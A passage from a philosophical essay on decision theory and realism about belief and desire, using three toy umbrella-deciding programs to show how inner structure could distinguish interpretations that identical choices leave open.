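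We also expect to be able to hand a goal to someone better informed. If a client's goal is only what all her probability–utility pairs share, her adviser can choose for her when one investment pays more than another in every state. But if one pays $10 in the first state and the other pays $50 in the second, he can't determine which to choose from the shared features and his own probabilities. "Policy" would be a better word for what the pairs share, because it describes what the agent would choose without suggesting that someone with different beliefs could pursue it.

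### What the inner workings could add

Lewis allowed an interpreter to use facts about the states of Karl's inner parts, so an interpretation could depend on how Karl arrives at his choices as well as on what he chooses. Elliott likewise suspects that degrees of belief are patterns of connections in the brain, which we identify by their normal role in relation to evidence and behaviour.

We can more easily see what such facts could settle if we replace the walker with a simple program that decides whether to take an umbrella. Here are three ways to build it.

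| | What it stores about the weather | What it stores about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | rain 0.6, dry 0.4 | umbrella 5 in either state; no umbrella 0 in rain, 10 if dry |
| Program 2 | rain 0.2, dry 0.8 | umbrella 15 in rain, 2.5 if dry; no umbrella 0 in rain, 5 if dry |
| Program 3 | nothing | umbrella 3 for rain, 2 for dry; no umbrella 0 for rain, 4 for dry |

Programs 1 and 2 multiply and add, while program 3 only adds. All three assign a value of 5 to taking the umbrella and 4 to leaving it. They also respond to forecasts the same way if programs 1 and 2 conditionalize and program 3 multiplies its stored values by how likely the forecast is in each state.

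With access to the first two programs, we can change the stored probability of rain to 0.3 and leave everything else alone, which no bet allows us to do. Program 1 then values taking the umbrella at 5 and leaving it at 7, so it leaves the umbrella. Program 2 values taking it at 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 6.25 and leaving it at 3.5, so it takes the umbrella. This is the adviser's problem again, but now we can find out which utilities each program uses. It also fits Elliott's idea that realists take belief and desire to be independent factors, since we can vary one and hold the other fixed.

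We have to know what the rest of a program does with a stored number before we can say what the number represents. A program that stored 6.4 and 4.6 and used Zynda's rule would, by Elliott's test, have the same beliefs as program 1. An agent may also maximize expected utility without multiplying and adding anything. Elliott points out that doing this arithmetic is only one way beliefs, desires and preferences could come to be related as the theory requires.

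Program 3 is the hard case for a realist. It stores state-values and has no separate probability that we could change. We could describe it with the beliefs of program 1 or those of program 2, and nothing inside it would support one description over the other. Its history might help if a programmer had calculated its numbers from a forecast and a list of utilities, because we could ask what those were, though they would be the programmer's beliefs and desires. Without such a history, and without other agents of its kind for comparison, the argument's conclusion seems true of program 3.
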